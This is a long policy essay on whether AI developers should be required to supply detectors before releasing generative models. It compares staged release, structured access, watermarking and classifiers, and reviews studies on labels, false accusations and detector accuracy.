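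A detector could strengthen the case for publication, but Shevlane and Dafoe see two obstacles. First, attackers can use the detector and keep only the texts that pass. When Grover's developers tried this, the surviving articles were harder to detect until the developers retrained the detector on many such articles. Knott and colleagues want everyone to have free access to a detector, and this is a reason against it. Second, a working detector may be impractical to use. To catch the fake executive, a company would have had to monitor its telephone calls and accept false alarms about genuine calls.

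Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the benefits to science and the economy. Their list of factors is useful, but it gives no way to measure them, so two people could apply it to GPT-2 and disagree.

Grover's developers were more cautious in practice than in their argument. Researchers had to email them for the larger versions for several months before the team published the files.

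### Structured access

Publishing files in stages gives a developer few options. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Microsoft researchers had a similar problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

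Shevlane proposes letting people use a model without giving them the information needed to copy it. The developer sets rules about who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from altering or reproducing the model to escape those rules. With GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, OpenAI allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow applications that wrote social media posts. It could monitor how customers used the model and block those who broke the rules.

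By this definition, GPT-2's release was not structured access, because nothing stopped users from modifying the files. Structured access also helps detection, because watermarks and output logs work best when the developer runs the model.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. He adds that publishing a model's files lets each user act freely but gives them no say in how others use the technology, and that the people who gain most may already be powerful. Employees, for example, cannot use AI surveillance software on their boss. These are good replies to the claim that openness spreads power evenly, but they offer less to a user whom a company has refused access, unless the outside oversight actually exists.

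### From Voice Engine to the restrictions of 2026

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It did not commit to a wider release, and it urged banks to stop verifying customers by voice.

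OpenAI thus had a way to identify the model's output and still held the model back. Someone who gets a call from what sounds like a relative in trouble probably won't run a detector before sending money. Knott and colleagues' rule might have allowed a general release if the watermark had been reliable enough, but the rule would have done little to protect that person.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a handful of partners because the model was so good at hacking. The programme was called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. The companies chose who took part until the US government began to intervene, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

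An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme that, by its own terms, created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available counterpart. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreign users, but it led Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

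On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but restricted it at the government's request. According to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases. The dispute is hard to settle because the administration has kept its framework secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.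 Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls this system arbitrary.

These cases show that a government can restrict a hosted model quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether the restrictions prevented attacks. GPT-5.6 was also in limited preview for only 12 days, while Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. Some testing had presumably taken place before the preview.

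### Comparing the two safeguards

Controlled access is most useful when the output does harm whether or not anyone knows where it came from. A program that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage if it carries a watermark. Detection helps most when the harm comes from mistaking the source, as when a teacher grades a chatbot's essay as a student's work. Access rules can hardly prevent that, because the student is an ordinary customer whose request looks much like one from a teacher who wants a sample essay. Both measures can help against disinformation, since a company can block an account that produces it in bulk and a platform can look for watermarks in what gets through.

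A developer can reverse either safeguard more fully if it has not handed over any files. Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it ran the model on its own service. OpenAI could have stopped GPT-2's release after any stage, but it could not have taken back the versions already published. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about today's models in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Detectors have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that publishing its detector would help adversaries evade it, and anyone who downloaded a copy can keep testing texts against it. A company can close or limit a detector it hosts. Even after a developer withdraws a model, the model's earlier output stays in circulation, and only detection can help with that.

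Controlled access and detection tools burden different people. Under controlled access, those who want to use the model may have to wait, accept monitoring or do without, and in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using. RANE warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A detector's false positives can hurt people who have never used the model and cannot opt out, such as a student whose own essay is flagged as AI-generated.

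Developers could use a limited preview to test a detector before public release. They know who the preview users are and can ask them which texts they wrote themselves, so they can measure the detector's errors on real work. The choice of testers would matter, because the partners in a cybersecurity preview are unlikely to write school essays, and a detector that performs well on their reports could still fail in a classroom.

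## The case against making detection a condition of release

Even a fairly accurate detector can do harm. People may misread its results, or a school may punish a student who used a chatbot only to translate their own essay. Critics of compulsory detection also object to its cost and to its effects on privacy and free expression. Some would rather authenticate genuine recordings than look for synthetic ones.

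### Trust in unmarked content

Some developers will ignore any rule, and some marks will get lost, so people may mistake unmarked AI-generated pictures for real ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, found that when only some AI-generated images carried labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic.

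People may also take a missing label as a sign that a post's claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and the last saw a set in which a third of the posts were mislabelled. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

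| Kind of post | Effect of having labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More people rejected the claim |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer people believed the claim |
| False claim, human-made image | More people believed the claim |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

Labels had a small benefit. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. But they were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones with labels, although that difference was barely statistically significant.

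A perfect detector would not solve this problem, because the photographs that misled people were human-made. A detector that missed AI content would make the problem worse. In comments on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, Google argued that a system that often misses AI-generated content could be worse than no detection if it wrongly reassures people.

The best reply is that these experiments tested visible labels, which the release rule does not require. A teacher who checks an essay can read an explanation of what a negative result means, while someone scrolling through posts looks at each one for a few seconds. But Knott and colleagues also want platforms to label AI-generated posts, and the findings count directly against that part of their plan.

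### How much labels change belief

Labels could also have too little effect to justify a law. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. On average, labels lowered belief in the claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In the first, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by only 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a "Manipulated" label. The plain label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post. All the images were misleading, so the experiments could not measure how labels affect honest content.

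Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an ordinary news article about a universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults and told half of them that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

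In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those whose message was labeled as written by an AI model or a human expert, 92% believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

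Even an explicit warning may not fully counter a deepfake's influence. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky made a fake video of a fictional official confessing to a bribe. In one of their three experiments, viewers rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among those who got no warning, 0.62 among those told beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group who watched a version with the confession drowned out by noise. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and some may have judged the official as a character in a story instead of weighing the video as evidence.

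These results make it unlikely that labels would destroy trust in honest AI-assisted work, and suggest that labels would give voters only modest protection. They are weaker evidence about teachers and employers, who would check a detector's result and act on it deliberately.

### Wrong accusations

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some groups unfairly comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven classifiers on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the classifiers flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and 97.8% of the essays were flagged by at least one classifier. The classifiers made far fewer mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

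The tools probably made these errors because many of them measured how predictable the words were. Language models tend to choose predictable words, and so do people with a small English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Later tests suggest that the bias Liang and colleagues found against non-native speakers is not inevitable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues, in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), built classifiers for essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate admissions. Their accuracy was nearly perfect, and they showed no evidence of this bias. Emi and Spero, who develop Pangram, also reported no such bias in their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). But the GRE team had many essays of the kind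 it wanted to classify, so a school that buys a general tool cannot assume the same result for its own students.

The finding does not directly apply to watermarks. A watermark check looks for matches with a secret key, not for predictable wording, so text written without the model matches only by chance, whatever the writer's vocabulary.

Watermarks could still disadvantage non-native writers in another way. If a student has Claude translate an essay she wrote herself, a detector would correctly find the watermark, but a teacher would be wrong to treat the result as proof of cheating.

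Knott and colleagues answer that a positive result should only lead to a conversation. That would prevent many unjust punishments, although innocent students would still have to defend themselves. Supporters of a detection requirement can add that suspicion hurts people even without detectors. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Believing this lowered demand for the outlet's newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality by about 10 percentage points. But labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the images, so more information about where content came from may not clear innocent people.

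### Marks on edited and translated text

In August 2026, Anthropic's announcement of its text watermark caused an outcry over the marking of human writing that Claude had only edited or translated. According to a Forbes report quoted on Slashdot, users panicked that AI-assisted writing would bear a permanent "scarlet letter". GeekWire pointed out that users could not turn the watermark off. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, told lawyers that a brief they had written themselves and sent to Claude for a grammar check might carry the same kind of mark as one Claude had drafted.

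EU law exempts grammar correction from marking, but Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, noted that the watermark could still appear on corrected text. An article written entirely by AI, meanwhile, could run without a label if an editor took responsibility for it. She found this perverse and blamed the design, because a watermark applied by the model cannot distinguish a full draft from a minor correction.

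Anthropic replied on 14 August that a light proofread may leave too little of the watermark to detect. This addresses most of the worry about having Claude correct commas, but it does not help writers who have Claude translate or heavily rewrite their work. The company added that the watermark does not show who the text's owner or author is.

John Gruber raised another case in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (Daring Fireball, 2026), which he wrote before Anthropic explained its method. An article written by a person will contain the mark if it quotes a marked passage. The detector that Knott and colleagues proposed would handle long quotations well, because a reader could see that the highlighted passages were in quotation marks. A detector that gives the whole article one score would be less fair.

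Some writers objected to the watermark itself. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complained that Anthropic treats "grey" and "overcast" as interchangeable when a careful author might have a reason to prefer one. Anthropic had cited a test in which Google compared about 20 million chatbot responses with and without a watermark and found that the share of positive ratings differed by 0.01%. 404 Media replied that ratings from chatbot users are a poor measure of good writing. That criticism of the test is fair, but without a watermark the model would still have chosen between the two words at random. 404 Media concluded that its real objection was to AI-generated text in general.

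The danger of stigma is better supported. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a series of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not people already suspected it. How people use AI may matter too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI models rated research papers with different statements about AI use. The models did not significantly lower their ratings for papers that disclosed help with writing, but all of them did when the statement named an AI as the author. Human reviewers may behave differently, but if they draw the same distinction, a mark that cannot separate help from authorship could harm a student who had her essay translated as much as one who had Claude write it.

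Defenders of the requirement can reply that the watermark is invisible and most readers will never check for it. Schools and employers can also decide which uses of AI they allow and, before running a detector, ask people how they used it. That would protect a student who used AI to translate an essay, if the student trusts the school enough to answer honestly.

### Small and open-weight developers

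Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026 but criticised the approach behind it. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) wrote that more regulatory complexity could harm European competitiveness while the technology was still developing. She also warned that a flood of "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" would make it harder for people to get clear context.

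In its comments on the earlier draft, Google objected to requiring at least two layers of marking. It also wanted lawmakers to drop the requirement to provide free detectors, or make providing them voluntary, partly because a detector can show attackers how to defeat the mark. Google added that developing marking methods in-house would probably cost smaller providers too much. Google has an interest in lighter rules, but a small company does have less money for this work than Google.

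A small developer could use another company's watermark. According to Massin, companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and ElevenLabs are working with Google to spread tools based on its watermark, SynthID. But if detection were a condition of release, a start-up that relied on a competitor's watermark might need that competitor's permission to launch. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring fair licences or paying for open-source tools, as Knott and colleagues suggested.

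The complaint about overlapping labels is a weaker objection to the release rule, because a watermark and a detector add nothing that readers can see. The overlapping labels would come from separate laws that require publishers and platforms to label content, and lawmakers can simplify those laws without dropping the detector requirement.

Money alone would not solve the problem for open-weight models, because users can remove the code that adds the watermark. Developers could try to build the watermark into the model itself, but Google argued that this is less robust and reduces quality more than having the surrounding system add it. Open-weight developers do not control the systems that other people build around their models.

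If regulators demanded a detector that withstands determined evasion, they might unintentionally ban open-weight releases. Researchers would lose models they can inspect and modify, and people with confidential documents would lose models they can run on their own machines. The best reply is that Knott and colleagues would also accept a classifier, which works without the user's cooperation. Whether a classifier would be good enough depends on the error rate regulators allow. By setting that rate, regulators would also decide whether companies may publish powerful models, a decision lawmakers should make openly.

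### Privacy and free expression

The risk to privacy depends on the method. According to Anthropic, nobody can trace its watermark to a person, an organisation or a conversation. Output logs, which store what every user received, are much more intrusive. Signed metadata can also contain personal information. Google warned that if providers could not remove it, attackers might use device identifiers or certificates in a file to track and harass people.

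Detection tools can also expose the content they check. A teacher may have to send a student's essay to the company that runs the detector, and a journalist may have to upload a leaked document. The draft EU code tried to limit this by requiring watermarks that a detector could find in a fragment of the content. Google called that requirement unworkable and thought it should be enough to tell users that the company would keep no exact copy, but that promise may not be enough for a journalist with a leaked document.

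A company could meet the release rule without logging anyone's conversations. A legislature worried about privacy could also forbid detectors from storing what people submit. These safeguards would answer most of the objection to watermarks, but would make it difficult to use output logs at all.

The greater danger to free expression is what platforms might do with a mark, since the mark itself does not stop anyone from publishing. In a 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues considered hiding AI-generated posts from users unless they asked to see them. They also suggested that platforms could face limits on how much AI-generated content they spread, similar to limits on industrial pollution.

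Suppose an immigrant writes political posts in her first language and has Claude translate them. If platforms had to restrict the posts that detectors flag, she could lose much of her audience, however accurate and original her posts are. Knott and colleagues argue that AI-generated posts do not express the poster's own views, but hers clearly do. Lawmakers could instead require developers to provide detectors without requiring platforms to restrict what the detectors find. This would allow more freedom of expression but give less protection against automated campaigns.

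### Authenticating genuine recordings

A rival proposal is to certify genuine content. A camera would sign each photograph when it is taken, editing software would record later changes, and the reader's device would display the history. The C2PA standard for signed metadata already supports this. Honest photographers have a reason to take part, and the scheme does not need forgers to cooperate. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring such certificates and cite YouTube, which shows the words "Captured with a camera" when the metadata confirms it.

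A signature proves less than many viewers might assume. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that valid credentials can show how someone made a file, but not whether the event in it happened. A camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a file's signed history can be authentic and still omit an important event.

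Authentication could also make people distrust genuine recordings that have no signature. If a witness films a police shooting on an old phone, people might not believe her. She could also have good reasons to remove a record of when and where she was filming. Detection carries the opposite risk, because viewers may become too trusting of fakes that aren't marked.

Authentication is little help with essays. A student's keyboard could record every keystroke, but that would be intrusive, and she could still retype a chatbot's answer. According to Google, critics including the organisation behind the Unicode text standard have objected that a recent C2PA method for attaching signed information to plain text is unworkable.

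Knott and colleagues treat authentication as a supplement to detection. They support new duties to promote authentication, but think rules for cameras and broadcasters do not belong in a law about AI. Combining the two methods makes sense, since authentication suits news organisations that want to prove where their photographs came from, but students may want to hide the origin of their essays, which makes detection more suitable there. But if authentication can often show where a photograph came from, there is less reason to delay an image model until its developer has a detector.

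### Whether origin is what readers need to know

Knott and colleagues argue that society relies on institutions built around human authors, such as exams and professional reputations, and that generative models let people bypass them. On this view, knowing where a text came from matters even if every sentence in it is true.

*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects that the origin of content is a poor guide to its authorship. A watermark does not record how much a person contributed, what she used the model for, or why. The paper also criticises treating AI labels as a sign that content is inaccurate or deceptive. The participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment made this mistake when they doubted true claims because the images were AI-generated.

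Evidence that a model wrote an essay can help the teacher judge whether her student did the thinking, though the translated essay shows how it can mislead her. The voter wants to know whether the event in a photograph happened. A real photograph of a different event can deceive him, and an AI-generated illustration may accompany a true story, so a warning about the content might be more useful to him than a label saying that AI made the image. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, telling people that an image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.18 for telling them that AI had generated it.

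Software can look for a watermark in millions of images at little cost, but somebody has to investigate an image before warning that it is misleading. This is the best argument for checking origin as a substitute for what readers want to know. It is fairly convincing when a teacher can follow up with questions, or when a platform is looking for a single group behind thousands of posts. It is much less convincing for a voter looking at one photograph, because even if he knows its origin, he still has to find out whether the event took place.

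## Whether a detector can be reliable enough

The case against compulsory detection would be much weaker if detectors rarely made mistakes. Their error rate depends on the detection method, the medium, and how people have altered the content since a model generated it.

### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark simple enough to check by hand. A language model typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. Before writing each token, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a better chance of selection. The watermark works on those scores:

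1. The software combines the preceding token, or the last few, with a secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token in the usual way, so green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.

After "Barack", the model is almost certain to write "Obama", and the bonus is too small to change that. The bonus affects the choice only where several tokens would fit.

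The same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same lists. Someone with the key can therefore rebuild the lists for any text, without running the model, and count the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists should hit green only as often as chance predicts. The checker measures the excess with

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The bottom is the standard deviation, which is how much the count usually varies by luck.

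Take a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the checker counts 130,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

and the chance that unmarked text would score this high is about 1 in 100,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged any text with z above 4. Their main test used about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each. Watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It flagged no human text, but 500 passages are far too few to confirm an error rate of a few in 100,000.

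The formula also assumes that each token is independent, but people repeat phrases when they write. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores still give more false positives than the theory predicts, so a developer should measure the false positive rate on human writing instead of relying on the formula.

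### SynthID-Text

The green bonus slightly distorts the model's writing, because it can make the model choose a green word over a red one it would otherwise have chosen. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that avoids this distortion. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

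SynthID-Text marks text by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, and the same token can be drawn more than once. The key and the previous four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every token in each round. The candidates are compared in pairs, the one with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random. The overall winner becomes the next token in the text. To check a text, someone with the key recalculates its tokens' scores and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

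Suppose there is only one round and the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the winner's average score is 0.5. The other half of the time they differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, for an average of 0.75. The overall average is 0.625, so the text contains some evidence of the watermark. But the scores are random, so over many sentences each word still wins half the time. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments, with each round adding less evidence than the one before.

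The same work includes the test on about 20 million chatbot responses that Anthropic cited to its critics. Google DeepMind sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down ratings differed significantly between the two. In a smaller test, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference. On one of Google's small models, the watermark added 0.57% to the time to generate each token.

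These results are good evidence that a developer can mark all its text without users noticing. Raschka points out in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, because the method changes only how the model selects words. But the live test measured user satisfaction, not detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately on publicly available models, where SynthID-Text detected more text than the best comparable watermark.

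### Where the signal is weak

In the worked example, 65% of the tokens were green. At that share, z equals 0.3 × √T, so it is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. A marked post of 50 tokens would usually score below a threshold of 4 and be missed. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch many such posts, but would also flag about 2% of human-written posts.

Watermarks are also hard to detect in factual answers and code, because the model often has little choice of next word. If "Mathematica" is the only possible next word, every candidate in the tournament is the same, and the winner's average score is 0.5, as in unmarked text. Most of the passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed were predictable in this way, often because the model was repeating memorised text. The detector caught every passage in the three-quarters where the model had the most choice. Dathathri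 and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, so text watermarks could get weaker as models improve.

Proofreading by a chatbot adds very few green tokens to an essay. Suppose a student writes an essay of 1,000 tokens and a chatbot replaces 50 of them. If 65% of the replacements are green and the rest of the essay is at the chance rate of 50%, the expected count is 507.5 and z is only about 0.5. Now suppose the chatbot wrote the essay and the student changed 50 tokens. If the green lists depend on the previous four tokens, each change can disturb five positions, or 250 in all. Even if those positions fall back to chance, z is still about 7. The detector would therefore flag the essay the chatbot wrote but not the one it proofread, which is roughly what a teacher would want.

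Heavier rewriting reduces detection far more. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used software to rewrite watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, and human raters judged most of the rewritten passages to be good quality. They also showed that an outsider can learn enough about a watermark to forge it, so even a strong positive result could come from text forged to embarrass someone.

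Detectors may perform worse in use than in laboratory tests, even on text nobody has tried to disguise, as OpenAI's 70% detection rate in Spanish suggests.

### What a positive result means

If p is the share of checked texts that a model wrote, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the chance that a flagged text is really AI-generated is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites an estimate that language models had altered at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. In the paper's own test, version 3.3.2 of the commercial classifier Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, or 0.02%, and caught about 66% of those that models had rewritten. The table compares the 0.02% false positive rate with a rate of 1%, keeping the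 detection rate at 66%.

| Share of checked texts that are AI-generated | Chance that a flag is right, if f = 1% | Chance that a flag is right, if f = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 40% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 77% |

The bottom row might describe essays typed in a supervised exam, where hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would be useless there. In the middle row, raising the detection rate from 66% to 100% would increase the first figure only from 40% to 50%, and cutting the false positive rate would help far more.

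Small tests cannot establish such low rates. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%. Even Pangram's single error in 5,000 is compatible with a rate as high as 0.11%, and at that rate most flags in the bottom row would be wrong.

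### Text classifiers

In 2023 and 2024, Srinivasan and Knott and colleagues expected classifiers to get worse as generative models improved. For text written entirely by a model, that hasn't happened yet, at least with the best commercial tools, but quality varies enormously between products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Some open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a summary of the study published by BFI, a University of Chicago research institute.

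Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial classifiers as they stood in June 2026. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, and had three leading models write passages from a plain prompt or in the style of a particular author.

| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
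| Style-imitating AI passages missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Error rates differed widely between kinds of writing, which the averages don't show. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. All three tools missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages that imitated an author's style.

General-purpose models have become good detectors too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written the prose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram, but the documents came from 24 public datasets. In a smaller sample, the accuracy of general-purpose models rose from 55% for GPT-4o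 in 2024, barely better than guessing, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These results weaken the claim that only developers can supply a reliable detector. A school can ask a chatbot made by a different company whether a document was AI-generated. Desai and colleagues put the cost of doing this with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per thousand documents.

Nakajima and Mizuno's study is the best evidence on the other side. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, then trained their own classifiers, set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on output from the version it was checking typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Trained only on the same company's earlier versions, it usually still caught more than 85%, but it caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an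 open-weight model from Meta. Detection dropped suddenly at these two versions, whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

Running all 23 classifiers side by side caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram 3.3.2 also struggled with Muse-Glimmer, missing 79.8% of its rewrites compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. Pangram's makers have since retired that version, and Nakajima and Mizuno did not test the newer one.

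This is a good argument for making the developer act before release. A developer has the new model's output before anyone else and can use it to train a classifier or share it with companies that make classifiers. Without that help, outside classifiers may be unreliable just when a new model becomes popular. The evidence comes from rewritten abstracts in one journal, so the size of the effect could be quite different for school essays.

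Text that a person wrote and a model polished is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about whether it counts as AI writing. The datasets in Desai and colleagues' study label a human text as AI prose once it has passed through a model, even if only 2% of the words changed. Pangram uses the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A researcher who used a model only to polish her English could easily be flagged too. The two tools caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts that had been disguised by software.

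Intermediate verdicts are also less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for Pangram's and GPTZero's "AI" verdicts, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results also counted as AI use. The two tools can disagree even about apparently clear cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero judged 108 to be human.

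### Images, audio and video

Image classifiers score well on standard tests. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.93% for its own classifier on a 2023 benchmark. If it misclassified real and generated images at the same rate, a newspaper that checked 1,000 genuine photographs would get about 50 false alarms. *AIGI-26* (2026) also points out that a benchmark's scores reflect only the generators that existed when researchers assembled it.

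Pictures also change as people share them. Many tests use clean files straight from the generator, and *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that the results may not hold after compression or screenshots. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 156 image-processing tools from public sources such as photography tutorials and software repositories, and tried them on 105 AI-generated images. They then found the most damaging tool for each of six leading classifiers. Its success rate ranged from about 25% against the least vulnerable classifier to 100% against the most vulnerable. These are worst cases, and most people who edit a picture will not pick the most damaging tool. But a 95% score on clean files is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on social media.

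Image watermarks are designed for reliable detection. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its system. The software adds the mark to a finished picture, so it works with any image generator. The team compared SynthID-O, a version supplied to partners, with other watermarks on images altered in many everyday ways. With every system set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit Jabarian and Imas used for text, SynthID-O missed the fewest marked images. The comparison does not cover the version Google uses in its own products. The team also wrote that perfect security against deliberate removal is impossible. They expect their conclusions about deployment and security to apply to audio too, but they tested only visual media.

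A laboratory detection rate would mean little for signed metadata, because software reads the metadata correctly when it is intact. Reliability depends on how many files still have their metadata when they reach a reader. Platforms mostly determine that share, and a developer cannot demonstrate it before release.

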